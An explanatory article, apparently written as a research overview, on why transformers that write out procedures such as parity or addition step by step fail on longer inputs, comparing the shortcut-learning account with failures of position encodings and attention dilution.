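# Why transformers that follow a written algorithm on short inputs fail on longer ones

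## Written procedures, longer inputs and how a transformer knows position

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences such as text, and most large language models are transformers. Researchers can train one to write out each step of a procedure for solving a problem, much as a pupil adds two numbers column by column. The model is often flawless on inputs as long as those in its training data, but its accuracy often collapses on longer ones. This is odd because the rule for each step does not depend on length, so adding the fiftieth pair of digits takes the same rule as adding the fifth. Researchers call success on the longer inputs length generalization, and they disagree about why it so often fails.

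### Predicting one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. In experiments on arithmetic, one digit or one bit is usually one token. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A surrounding program picks one, commonly the most probable, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training data. The causal mask ensures that each prediction depends only on the tokens before the one being predicted.

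Attention is the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the first transformer around it. It amounts to a weighted look-up. For the token at each position *i* the network computes three lists of numbers, a query *qᵢ*, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. It then compares the query with the key of every position *j* up to *i*:

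score(*i*, *j*) = *qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*

weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(score(*i*, *j*)) / Σₗ exp(score(*i*, *l*)), summing over all *l* ≤ *i*

output(*i*) = Σⱼ weight(*i*, *j*) *vⱼ*

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and the weights add up to one. If one key matches far better than the rest, it gets nearly all the weight and the output is close to a copy of its value. If all keys match equally well, the output is the average of all the values.

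A layer runs several of these look-ups, called heads, in parallel, then applies a small network to each position separately. The original transformer, a translation system, used six layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation. Later models have more layers, but each model uses the same number for every input.

### Why a fixed stack has trouble with a long loop

A procedure over *n* items may need *n* steps, each using the result of the one before, but a forward pass (one run through the stack) has only as many successive stages as the network has layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes depth as a bound on the number of serial computations. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the concrete case of finite-state machines, which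 read symbols one by one and move between a fixed set of states. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can simulate every such machine on inputs of every length.

Some loops don't run into this limit. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A person would naturally go through the string bit by bit, flipping a running answer at each 1, but it also works to count all the ones at once and check whether the total is even. Li and colleagues note that a single layer is enough for parity in practice. So a network may have more than one way to get the right answer on short strings, and these methods may give different answers on longer strings.

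### The scratchpad

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) changed the task but kept the network's architecture. They trained models to write the intermediate steps of a computation into a stretch of text, called a scratchpad, before giving the answer. The model runs a new forward pass for each token it writes, and that pass can attend to all the earlier text. A loop of *n* steps thus becomes *n* small predictions if each step is one token, though a more elaborate step may take several. When the steps are free-form prose, the method is usually called chain of thought.

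Nye and colleagues illustrate addition with 29 + 57. The scratchpad opens with the full sum and a carry of 0. The next line keeps the unfinished digits, 2 + 5, and records a 6 and a carry of 1, because 9 + 7 = 16. The line after that records 86 with a carry of 0, and the answer follows. They trained models on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten digits. Models without the scratchpad failed completely on these longer sums. With the scratchpad, accuracy rose steadily with model size, up to the largest model they tried, which had one billion parameters.

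The paper gives several reasons why writing should help. The amount of computation can grow with the size of the problem. The intermediate state is in the text, where attention can reach it, so the network doesn't have to preserve it in its activations. Writing also rounds each state to a definite token, so small numerical errors are less likely to compound. But the model can still write a wrong token, and later steps will build on it. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a scratchpad preserves state but doesn't check the move from one state to the next.

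Written steps provably increase the range of problems a transformer can solve. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth with *T* written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the length is enough to simulate any finite-state machine. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that training on short examples will find them, which length generalization requires.

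### Parity, step by step

Parity has become the standard small test of the scratchpad, largely in the format used in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The input is an opening marker, the bits and a closing marker. The scratchpad then gives the running parity, which is the parity of all bits up to and including the current one. For the input 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, the correct scratchpad is 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0.

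| Step | Current bit | Last parity | New parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 (at the start) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last entry is the answer: the string has six ones, an even number.

Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024) point out in *Your Context Is Not an Array* that each row involves three jobs. The model must find the current bit, find the last parity and combine the two. Combining them is the state update, and it is trivial. The new parity is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they agree. There are only four cases, and a modest training set contains each of them thousands of times. The last parity is also easy to find because it is always the most recent token on the page (at step 1 there is none, and the model must start from 0).

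Finding the current bit is harder. At step 5 in the table, the most recent token is the fourth parity, and the fifth input bit is eight tokens before it. In a string of *n* bits, the bit to read is always *n* tokens before the most recent one. This distance stays constant within a problem but changes with the length of the string, from eight here to forty for a string of forty bits. One can also identify the bit by its rank, since the fifth parity needs the fifth bit, but in a long enough string the rank exceeds any rank in the training data.

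Ebrahimi and colleagues call this kind of look-up index-based addressing, and contrast it with content-based addressing, where the model finds a token by its value or by the tokens next to it. Content doesn't help in a bare string of bits, because a key that encodes only "this is a 1" cannot distinguish the fifth bit from any other 1. The network needs some information about each token's position.

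### How position gets into the network

Attention by itself supplies very little of that information, because the weighted sum in a single look-up stays the same when the earlier tokens are shuffled. Designers have therefore added position encodings. Four kinds matter here, as does the option of adding none.

The most direct way to represent position is a learned absolute encoding. The network stores one trained vector for each position and adds it to the token's own vector before the first layer, so a 1 in fifth place enters as the vector for "1" plus the vector for "place five". OpenAI's GPT-3 used this method. The table of position vectors has a fixed number of rows, which limits how long a text the model can take. Vaswani and colleagues preferred to compute the vector from sines and cosines of the position, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 times 2π. This formula gives a vector for any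 position.

A relative encoding uses the distance between two tokens. Google's T5 model adds a learned number *b*(*i* − *j*) to the attention score of positions *i* and *j*. Each short distance has its own number, and longer distances are grouped into buckets that share a number and widen logarithmically (*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, 2024). All distances beyond a threshold get the same number.

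*Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced a simpler relative scheme called ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases. It subtracts a fixed penalty *r*(*i* − *j*) from each attention score, without learning any position parameters, so a token counts for less the further back it is. Each head has its own slope *r*, ranging from 1/2 down to 1/256 in a model with eight heads, so some heads attend mostly to the last few tokens while others attend much further back.

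Rotary encoding treats the query and the key as sets of points in a plane and rotates each point by an angle proportional to its token's position. Each rotation reflects an absolute position, but the score of two rotated vectors depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on the distance between the tokens. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme as a core component of modern transformers.

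The remaining option, known as NoPE, is to add no positional encoding. The model can still get position from the causal mask. The token in position *i* can attend to exactly *i* tokens, counting itself, so a head that spreads its weight evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/*i*, and later layers can compute *i* from that. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained small classifiers to predict a token's position from the internal vectors of a trained NoPE model with 1.3 billion parameters. By the middle layers, the predictions were about as accurate as for a model with learned position vectors. Training failed when they removed both the mask and the encoding, which is consistent with the mask supplying the information. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding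 on Length Generalization in Transformers*, later proved that the first layer of a NoPE model with a causal mask can recover absolute positions, and that the layers above can turn these into relative ones.

### Counting mistakes

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) use the standard definition of length generalization in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, where a model is trained on inputs of length at most *L* and tested on longer ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues, for instance, mostly trained on lengths up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. The measure of length is partly a choice. For parity, it is normally the number of bits. But because each 1 changes the running parity and a 0 does not, Anil and colleagues also ran a version in which every input had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied.

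The strictest common score is exact match, the share of outputs in which every token is correct. It is very demanding when applied to the whole scratchpad but lenient when applied only to the final parity bit, since random guessing gets half of the answers right. Per-step accuracy is the share of single steps that are correct given the text before them, even if that text contains a mistake. If a model writes a wrong parity at step 3 and then applies the rule correctly to that wrong value, it has made only one mistake, but every later entry will differ from the answer key until a second mistake cancels the first.

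The two scores are connected. Let each step be correct with probability *p*, given that all earlier steps were correct, and let *p* be the same at every step and for every input length. The chance of a perfect scratchpad of *n* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.99 a perfect run of 20 steps has a probability of about 82%, one of 40 steps about 67%, and one of 100 steps about 37%. A model that is right 99 times in 100 will thus spoil most of its long runs without getting any worse at the individual step. (The final parity bit alone would still be right about 57% of the time at 100 steps, because slips cancel in pairs.)

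This decline is smooth, with no sudden change at *L*. It differs from a jump in the error rate at the trained length. If the same model kept its 99% accuracy for 20 steps and then fell to guessing, its chance of completing 40 steps without an error would be less than one in a million. Anil and colleagues observed both patterns. In a version of parity phrased as coin flips, a large model whose fine-tuning examples each included several worked solutions in the prompt kept a roughly constant error rate from step to step. In models fine-tuned on scratchpads without such examples, the error rate rose abruptly once the input was longer than any in training. These models even made errors in the early steps of long inputs, which they performed correctly on short ones. Compounding cannot explain these early errors, because few mistakes could have accumulated by then.

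### The rival explanations

Anil and colleagues argue that training favours a parallel shortcut, such as counting the ones, that works only at the trained lengths. Press and colleagues blame the position encoding, which gives the network unfamiliar signals past the trained length. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that the model can perform the state update but cannot keep track of its position in the text, because it has no reliable way to reach a token by index. Kazemnejad and colleagues find that results depend heavily on the layout of the scratchpad, which suggests that some written formats require look-ups a transformer cannot learn for every length. Hou and colleagues raise the possibility that a model executes each step almost perfectly but still fails on a long run because its occasional errors accumulate.

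## The case that training teaches a shortcut instead of the procedure

Training adjusts a network until it predicts the tokens in its examples, whatever method it uses. Suppose every training string for parity has at most 20 bits. A network could count the ones and look up "even" or "odd" in a learned table that covers counts from 0 to 20. This method makes no errors in training, so the training score does not favour updating the parity bit by bit, but the table has no entry for 21. On the shortcut view, training usually finds something like this table because attention can pool many tokens at once.

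A network can still learn a shortcut when it writes out the steps. Each step is another token to predict, and the network may predict it from a pattern that agrees with the stated rule only at the trained lengths. It could get the fifth parity by counting the ones among the first five bits instead of updating the fourth parity. It could also apply the rule properly but find the current bit through an attention pattern that works only in short strings. Either way, the scratchpad would be correct up to the length of the longest training example.

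Anil and colleagues found that training loss (the error that training minimizes) is a poor guide to which solution a network has learned. They trained parity models that differed only in learning rate and batch size. The models reached roughly the same loss on familiar lengths, but their accuracy on longer strings varied widely. The title of *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) indicates a similar result for sorting.

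### Parity and short programs

The main experiments used LaMDA, a family of Google language models already trained on ordinary text. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned these models, training them further on examples of one task. At first the models had to answer immediately, without a scratchpad. For parity, the team fine-tuned models of 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters on strings of up to about 20 bits (the main text gives 10 to 21 bits, the appendix 3 to 20) and tested them on strings of up to 40. All four models were nearly perfect at the trained lengths and failed on longer strings. Size made little difference, although the largest model had about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest.

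The second task, Boolean variable assignment, uses short Python programs in which each line sets a variable to True or False, often by combining or negating earlier variables. The model must give the value of the variable on the last line. In the "chain-like" version, almost every line depends on earlier results, so few lines can safely be skipped. The models were trained on programs of 3 to 8 operations and tested on programs of up to 19. Accuracy again fell quickly as the programs got longer.

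To judge how bad this was, the team also trained a model on the same programs with the lines shuffled, which makes them impossible to execute and leaves only loose statistical clues to the answer. On the longer programs, the models trained on intact code did about as well as this baseline, so whatever they had learned from the order of the lines didn't help them there.

A further test, on more varied programs of up to 32 lines, suggests what a model learns instead. Performance depended less on the number of lines than on the longest chain of dependencies leading to the final variable. The model did well on programs of 20 operations, more than any in its training data, if that chain was no longer than those in training. This is how a stack of layers would behave if it resolved many assignments in parallel and followed each chain link by link, whereas a line-by-line interpreter would be sensitive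 to the number of lines.

### Thirty bits and a varying number of ones

A longer string of bits contains more tokens and usually more ones, and either could cause a model to fail. Anil and colleagues separated the two by using a version of parity in which every string has 30 bits. They trained models on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested them on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% inside the trained range and no better than guessing outside it.

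The errors were regular because the models tended to answer 1 when the string was mostly ones and 0 when it was mostly zeros. An answer of 1 is right for 25 ones, wrong for 26 and right for 27, so accuracy swung between zero and nearly 100% as the count rose. The team concluded that the models were counting the ones and applying thresholds to the count, a method in which nothing learned on one range of counts helps with another.

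Unfamiliar positions cannot explain this result, because every position in the test strings had also occurred in training. The amount of work cannot explain it either. A network that flipped a running answer at each one would have less to do with 5 ones than with 15, but the models also failed on strings with fewer ones than they had trained on. That failure is the best single piece of evidence for a counting shortcut. However, these models wrote no steps, and a fixed stack of layers has little room for 30 successive flips in any case. It would take another experiment to show whether written steps lead a network to a different method.

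### With the steps written out

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models on scratchpads for both tasks. The parity scratchpad listed the running parities. In the program scratchpad, the model copied out the code and added a comment after each line with the value just assigned. Performance still collapsed beyond the trained lengths, much as before. Nye and colleagues had reported some success with longer sums, but Anil and colleagues found no such success on either task.

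The team then looked for a cause in the architecture. LaMDA uses T5's relative position encoding, and its learned values for long distances might not have been trained if all the examples were short. Predicting an end-of-text token can also do harm, because a model may learn to stop at the usual length. To rule out both causes, the team padded the strings with dummy tokens. They put the same number before the bits as before the parities, and the same number after the bits as after the parities, while keeping the total length constant. The bit that each step needed was then always the same distance away, whatever the length of the string. Padding helped, but the model still made many errors on longer strings.

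The network made mistakes even in the early steps of long strings. The update in those steps is the same as in a short string, so the problem was probably attention, with the network reading the wrong bit. Anil and colleagues blamed distractors, meaning tokens in the context that the current step does not need. They tested this with four models, all on padded strings. They left the first unmasked. In the second they masked all the earlier parities except the last, in the third the input bits that the step did not need, and in the fourth both. The fourth model generalized perfectly to the longer strings. The unneeded input bits hurt performance more than the old parities did.

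Masking in effect does the look-up in advance by marking where the network should read. The network then only has to combine a bit with the last parity, and a transformer can evidently learn to do that in a way that works at every tested length. This counts against the strongest version of the shortcut view, that the network never learns the rule. It fits better with a network that has learned the rule but finds the bit unreliably. However, the masked models were trained with the masks, so they may have learned an update that the unmasked model never did. Later researchers followed this up by mapping where attention goes and by interleaving the input with the written steps.

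The paper's conclusion attributes the failures both with and without a scratchpad to "non-sequential" patterns. The distractor experiment supports this explanation of the scratchpad failures only if a faulty look-up counts as a shortcut.

### A short template carried to twenty coin flips

Few-shot prompting can also get a model to follow a procedure. Instead of fine-tuning the network's parameters, the user puts a few worked examples before the question. Anil and colleagues tried this with a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model. They rephrased parity as a story about a coin that starts heads up, which each named person either flips or leaves alone. The worked solutions covered only a few flips and stated which side was up after each one. The model applied this template to problems with 20 flips, with accuracy the paper describes as "highly nontrivial".

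This result is evidence against the view that transformers cannot extend a written procedure. It is weaker evidence against the claim that *training* teaches a shortcut, and one comparison supports that claim. With no worked examples in the prompt, a model fine-tuned on the coin problems did better than the original model at shorter lengths but worse at the longest. Fine-tuning had apparently replaced a method that worked on longer problems with one that did not.

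Including worked examples in the prompts during fine-tuning largely fixed the failures on longer inputs for the coin flips, but not for the programs. The team suspected this was because the model was already good at the coin problems before fine-tuning and poor at the programs. To test this, they reworded the coin problems in a style that the model handled badly before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with worked examples then failed on longer inputs there too. On this account, a model can keep a method it already has through fine-tuning, but any method it has to learn from short examples will be brittle.

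The coin story also differs from a bare string of bits because each sentence in the question has a number and a person's name, and the matching step of the solution repeats both. The model can therefore find the current flip by matching the number and name. This wording, rather than prompting itself, may explain part of the advantage over bit strings.

### Fragments of computations already seen

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri of the research institute Ai2 and colleagues, is the best-known statement of the shortcut view. They represented each problem as a graph whose nodes are elementary operations. For 7 × 49, these include the products 7 × 9 and 7 × 4, the carry and the final addition. They proposed that transformers solve such problems by "linearized subgraph matching". On this account, the model matches pieces of the graph to similar pieces in its training data, reuses their results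 and strings them together. It doesn't need a general method for composing the pieces, and it fails when a problem is large enough to contain too many unfamiliar ones.

*Faith and fate*, a web summary by Dziri (2023), describes tests of transformers on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem (one that builds its answer from the answers to smaller subproblems). GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Adding worked scratchpads (examples with the intermediate steps written out) to the prompt raised the three-digit score to 92%, but accuracy on the most complex problems stayed near zero.

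The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplications with every step written out. In *Faith and Fate*, a commentary on the paper, Gallagher (2024) reads from the paper's chart that accuracy was between 92% and 100% for the sizes in the training data, which went up to two digits by three, and much worse for anything larger. Dziri reports that the team kept training long after accuracy on familiar sizes had levelled off, in case a general method emerged late, but none did, with or without scratchpads.

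Two further analyses address the matching claim. The team counted how often the partial computations in each test problem had appeared in training. They had appeared more often for problems the model solved than for problems it got wrong. The model's wrong products also often had the right first and last digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so 7 × 49 ends in 3, as 7 × 9 does. A network can learn this pattern directly from pairs of questions and answers.

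The digits are good evidence that models use partial shortcuts. The link with familiar parts is weaker evidence, because a model that carried out the procedure but slipped more often on rare products would show the same link. Dziri also reports that the models usually got single steps right but failed to combine them, and argues theoretically that errors grow rapidly with problem size. A score near zero on large multiplications could therefore come from faulty execution as well as from matching.

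### Newer evidence for the shortcut view

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, revived the claim with small models trained from scratch on strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moved the letters one place to the left. Each problem applied two operations in a row, with the intermediate string written out. Models trained on three of the four possible pairings wrote a correct intermediate string for the fourth but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time.

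A second result concerns the order of the two operations, which does not affect the final string. When models that had seen only one order were asked for the other, they always wrote the wrong intermediate string but reached the right answer, evidently because they reproduced the sequence they knew. Checking only the final answer would not have revealed that they had failed to follow the requested procedure. The team attributes failures on unfamiliar lengths to the same dependence on training data. But they also found that adding unseen cases in a proportion of about 0.015% during further training was enough for the models to adapt quickly, so the models must already have been close to having the missing ability.

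The most detailed evidence for the claim that training fits the easiest pattern first comes from Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*. They trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits and recorded when the models learned each digit of the sum. Pupils start with the units because carries go from right to left. The transformers learned the thousands digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first.

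The explanation lies in what a single input digit reveals about the sum. Let *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ be one of the four numbers and *e*₀*e*₁*e*₂*e*₃ the sum, with the highest digit first. The mutual information *I*(*X*, *Y*) measures how much knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*, and it is zero if knowing *X* is no help. For uniformly random numbers,

*I*(*a*₁, *e*₀) > 0, but *I*(*aᵢ*, *eⱼ*) = 0 for every *j* > 0.

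A large first digit makes a large total likelier, whereas the last digit of one number says nothing about the last digit of the sum while the other three numbers are unknown. That changes once the carry out of a column is known:

*I*(*aᵢ*, *eᵢ* | *cᵢ*₋₁) > 0 for *i* = 1, 2, 3,

where *cᵢ*₋₁ is the carry from column *i* into the next column to the left. If the units carry nothing, for instance, the last digit of the sum is just the total of the four last digits, and a large digit in one number makes a large result likelier. The top digit therefore offers an immediate statistical clue, and learning it gives the network information about carries that makes the next digit down easier to learn.

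The team tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. A pupil working from the right would still get the other three digits. The transformers mostly did no better than guessing on those digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The same happened when the team kept the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the training score, so the random labels were not to blame. The team reports similar behaviour in larger models and with scratchpads. However, the main experiments concern the order in which a network learns to give direct answers, and a network could start from a crude correlation and still end up with a sound method.

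### How much one format can show

The main reply is that a model fine-tuned in one format is weak evidence about the architecture. A different layout, mix of examples or position encoding might have led the same network to learn a method that works on longer inputs. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed how much such choices can matter in a related task. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, along with the centre and the tip of one arm, and must write out the nodes of that arm in order. Only the first node after the centre is hard to choose, because each later node follows from the previous one by a single look-up.

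During training the model always sees the correct earlier nodes. It therefore learns the look-up, which accounts for nearly all the tokens, but gets very little practice at choosing the right arm and ends up picking one at random. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who devised the task, took this to suggest that next-token training might be inadequate for planning. But Frydenlund got models to learn the task with standard training after minor changes, such as having the model first list the arm's nodes in numerical order. With that scratchpad, every run succeeded on graphs with five-node arms, but few or no runs succeeded on the largest graphs. The models were tested on graphs of the same size as those they were trained on, so the experiment shows that the task can be learned, but not whether models can generalize to longer inputs.

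Some of the original numbers are also out of date. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications with no written reasoning, compared with 59% for GPT-4. Frontier models still can't multiply five-digit numbers without writing out steps. The finding that scale alone does not help has held up better. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), transformers were trained on written solutions to puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and then tested on sizes 8 to 10. Success depended heavily on the puzzle's structure, not the model's size.

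The general claim that transformers can only match fragments no longer holds. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that they learn the algorithm, but only with the right data. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) credits Hou and colleagues with achieving robust length generalization through a format in which each step copies the previous state with small local changes. Gallagher draws a similar lesson from Abacus embeddings, which mark each digit's place within its number and let transformers add numbers far longer than those in training. If transformers could only match fragments, changing how they represent digits should not have fixed their failures on longer additions. The same change helped much less with multiplication, the task on which *Faith and Fate* based its case.

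## The case that position encodings fail beyond the trained length

In the parity scratchpad, the distance between a written step and the bit it needs depends on the length of the string. Number the tokens from 0. The opening marker is token 0, the *n* bits are tokens 1 to *n*, and the closing marker is token *n* + 1. The model predicts the first parity from the closing marker, the second parity from the first, and so on, so it predicts parity *k* from token *n* + *k*. The bit it needs is token *k*, and the distance between the two is

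(*n* + *k*) − *k* = *n*.

The step number cancels out, leaving only the length of the string.

| Bits in the string | Positions of the bits | Positions the model predicts from | Distance to the needed bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1–10 | 11–20 | 10 |
| 20 | 1–20 | 21–40 | 20 |
| 40 | 1–40 | 41–80 | 40 |

A model trained on strings of 10 to 20 bits has therefore practiced reading 10 to 20 tokens back, but a 40-bit string requires it to read 40 tokens back from the first step. Even in training, the last prediction for a 20-bit string can attend to a bit 39 tokens back, but that bit is never the right one, so the model learns to ignore it. A model that kept reading 20 tokens back in a 40-bit string would start with the 21st bit instead of the first.

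This helps explain the mistakes that Anil and colleagues saw in the early steps of long strings. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because many errors remained when they used padding to keep the distance constant.

Longer strings usually contain both unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar distances between tokens. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) tested the effect of distance alone. Every input was 256 tokens long in both training and testing, so all positions were familiar. The task was to copy ten tokens after a delay, which ranged from 15 to 25 tokens in training. Accuracy was high at those delays and fell at shorter and longer ones. Each token was scored given the correct text before it, so errors could not compound. An unfamiliar distance is therefore enough to cause failure, even at familiar positions.

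### How each encoding breaks

A learned absolute encoding has the simplest defect. If no training sequence reaches position *j*, the vector *pⱼ* never enters a computation and training has no reason to change it. The only thing that can alter it is weight decay, a routine shrinking of all parameters, which gives the update

*pⱼ* ← (1 − *ηλ*) *pⱼ*,

where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* the strength of the decay. The vector keeps its random starting value if *λ* is zero and otherwise shrinks towards zero. Either way it contains no information about the task. With parity strings of up to 20 bits, the trained positions end at about 41, which is where a 40-bit string needs its first prediction.

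Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, measured the effect in a transformer with one layer and one head. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, drawn from 20 symbols, to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. With learned absolute position vectors, accuracy was 100% at the trained lengths and about 7% at longer ones, where guessing would give 5%. On the longer sequences, the head kept attending to a place inside the trained range. Stretching the table of trained vectors over the longer sequence didn't help, and neither did reusing the last trained vector for all later positions.

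The sine and cosine formula supplies a vector for any position, but the rest of the network has only learned to use the vectors that appeared in training. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) argues that the position vectors of a longer input spread into dimensions that carried only meaning during training, and interfere with them. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, show that sines and cosines can express "read the previous token" at every length. But when they fitted an attention head to follow this rule on 20 tokens, its attention peaked in the right place at only 45% of the new positions in a 60-token sequence, and at 34% in a 128-token one.

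T5's relative bias assigns a value to every distance, but all distances beyond a threshold share one value, so the bias cannot distinguish a distant token from its neighbours. In Singh and colleagues' copying task, the accuracy of a model with a T5-style bias fell from 100% to 44% as the sequences grew.

ALiBi has a different weakness because its penalty grows linearly with distance. If position alone determines the score, the nearest token always scores highest. Han and colleagues prove more generally that any score that changes linearly with position is highest at one end of the text. Singh and colleagues found that an ALiBi head could copy the token one place back with about 97% accuracy, but the token two places back with only 11% to 13% accuracy. The needed parity bit usually lies much further inside the text than that.

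Rotary encoding rotates pairs of numbers as the position increases, some quickly and others slowly. The fast pairs go through many full turns within a training text, but the slow ones may complete only part of a turn. Longer texts can therefore rotate the slow pairs to angles that did not occur in training. The random-float paper cites a proof that attention scores can become extremely large at distances longer than those in training.

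Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* that the failure can be abrupt. They trained language models with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens and asked them to retrieve a single fact planted in a text. With rotary encoding and ordinary attention, accuracy was 100% at the trained length and zero at twice that length. They then applied YaRN, a method that slows the rotations so that greater distances give angles more like those seen in training, and also sharpens attention. Without retraining, accuracy rose to 99% at twice the trained length and 44% at sixteen times.

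However, rotary encoding must have another problem besides unfamiliar angles, because it also did worst in the copying experiment by Nevermann and Gros, where the fixed context kept the angles within the trained range.

A NoPE model has no position vectors that could go untrained, but it must infer positions itself, and its method may also depend on length. If it relies on the weight 1/*i* that a head at position *i* gives the first token when it spreads its attention evenly, that weight differs by about 0.0024 between positions 20 and 21 and by about 0.0006 between positions 40 and 41, so neighbouring positions get harder to tell apart as the text grows.

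Hu and colleagues found signs that NoPE models overfit to the positions they see in training. They tested one such model, which attended to selected blocks of text, after 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. Small classifiers predicted a token's absolute position from its internal vectors more accurately after 30,000 steps than after 10,000. Between the two tests, the model's average retrieval score rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at the trained length but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at sixteen times that length.

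### Five encodings compared

Kazemnejad and colleagues ran an influential early comparison of position encodings. They trained transformers of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and parity. They ran each task three times with each of five options: sinusoidal absolute vectors, T5's bias, ALiBi, rotary and no position encoding (NoPE). The comparison excluded learned absolute vectors because they have no learned value for positions absent from training.

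All five methods did almost perfectly at the trained lengths on most tasks. On longer inputs, NoPE ranked best overall, followed closely by T5's bias, with ALiBi in the middle. Rotary and absolute encoding did poorly. Although rotary encoding is relative, its results and attention patterns resembled those of absolute encoding. NoPE's attention patterns were closest to those of T5's bias. These rankings only compare the methods with each other, so the best method on a task may still fail to solve it.

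The choice of encoding still mattered when models used a scratchpad. Across all five encodings and every scratchpad layout tried, writing out the steps helped only with addition. On that task, models with the two best encodings split their attention between the current step and the distant input. Models with ALiBi attended mostly to recent tokens, which is a disadvantage when each step depends on the original digits.

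Most of the tests went no further than twice the trained length. Hu and colleagues' results at that length agree with NoPE's good ranking, as their NoPE model still retrieved a single fact 92% of the time. At four times the trained length, the rate fell to 44%. Nevermann and Gros also found NoPE best in their main experiment, but small models using it had difficulty learning even the trained distances, while the explicit encodings were much more stable.

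The best position encoding also depends on the task. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven formal theories of what transformers can do against small trained models that answered in a single pass. The models needed different encodings for different tasks to handle longer inputs, and the theories do not account for this.

### Attention spread over more tokens

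An encoding can point to the right token and still fail because too many other tokens share the attention. *AdaRoPE* (2026) calls this attention dilution. The attention weights add up to one, so each extra token takes a small share from the rest. Suppose the needed token scores *m* points higher than every other token in a text of *L* tokens. Its weight is then

*a*(*L*) = 1 / (1 + (*L* − 1) *e*⁻ᵐ).

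With *m* = 5, the needed token gets about 79% of the attention in a text of 40 tokens, 65% in one of 80 and 16% in one of 800.

Singh and colleagues showed that a rotary head can keep its rule while losing attention in this way. The rotary score depends only on distance, so a rule such as "read three places back" stays the same at every length. In their experiments, attention peaked at the correct distance in every run and at every length tested, but the peak was lower at longer lengths. Accuracy at copying the previous token fell from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48. For copying three places back, the fitted curve gives the needed token a weight of about 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.69 at 48.

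These results are compatible with rotary encoding's poor performance elsewhere because the tasks differ. Copying from one to three places back requires only a short, fixed distance, which fast rotations can mark well, whereas parity requires a distance that changes with the string.

By this formula, the lead *m* must grow in step with the logarithm of the number of tokens to keep the weight constant. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a method called SSMax that multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to that logarithm, so the gap between the best score and the rest widens as the text grows.

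Hu and colleagues tried a gentler version on a model with ordinary attention and a modified rotary encoding that omits the slow rotations. For a token at position *p*, counted from zero, they multiplied the query by

1 + 0.1 ln(max((*p* + 1)/8192, 1)).

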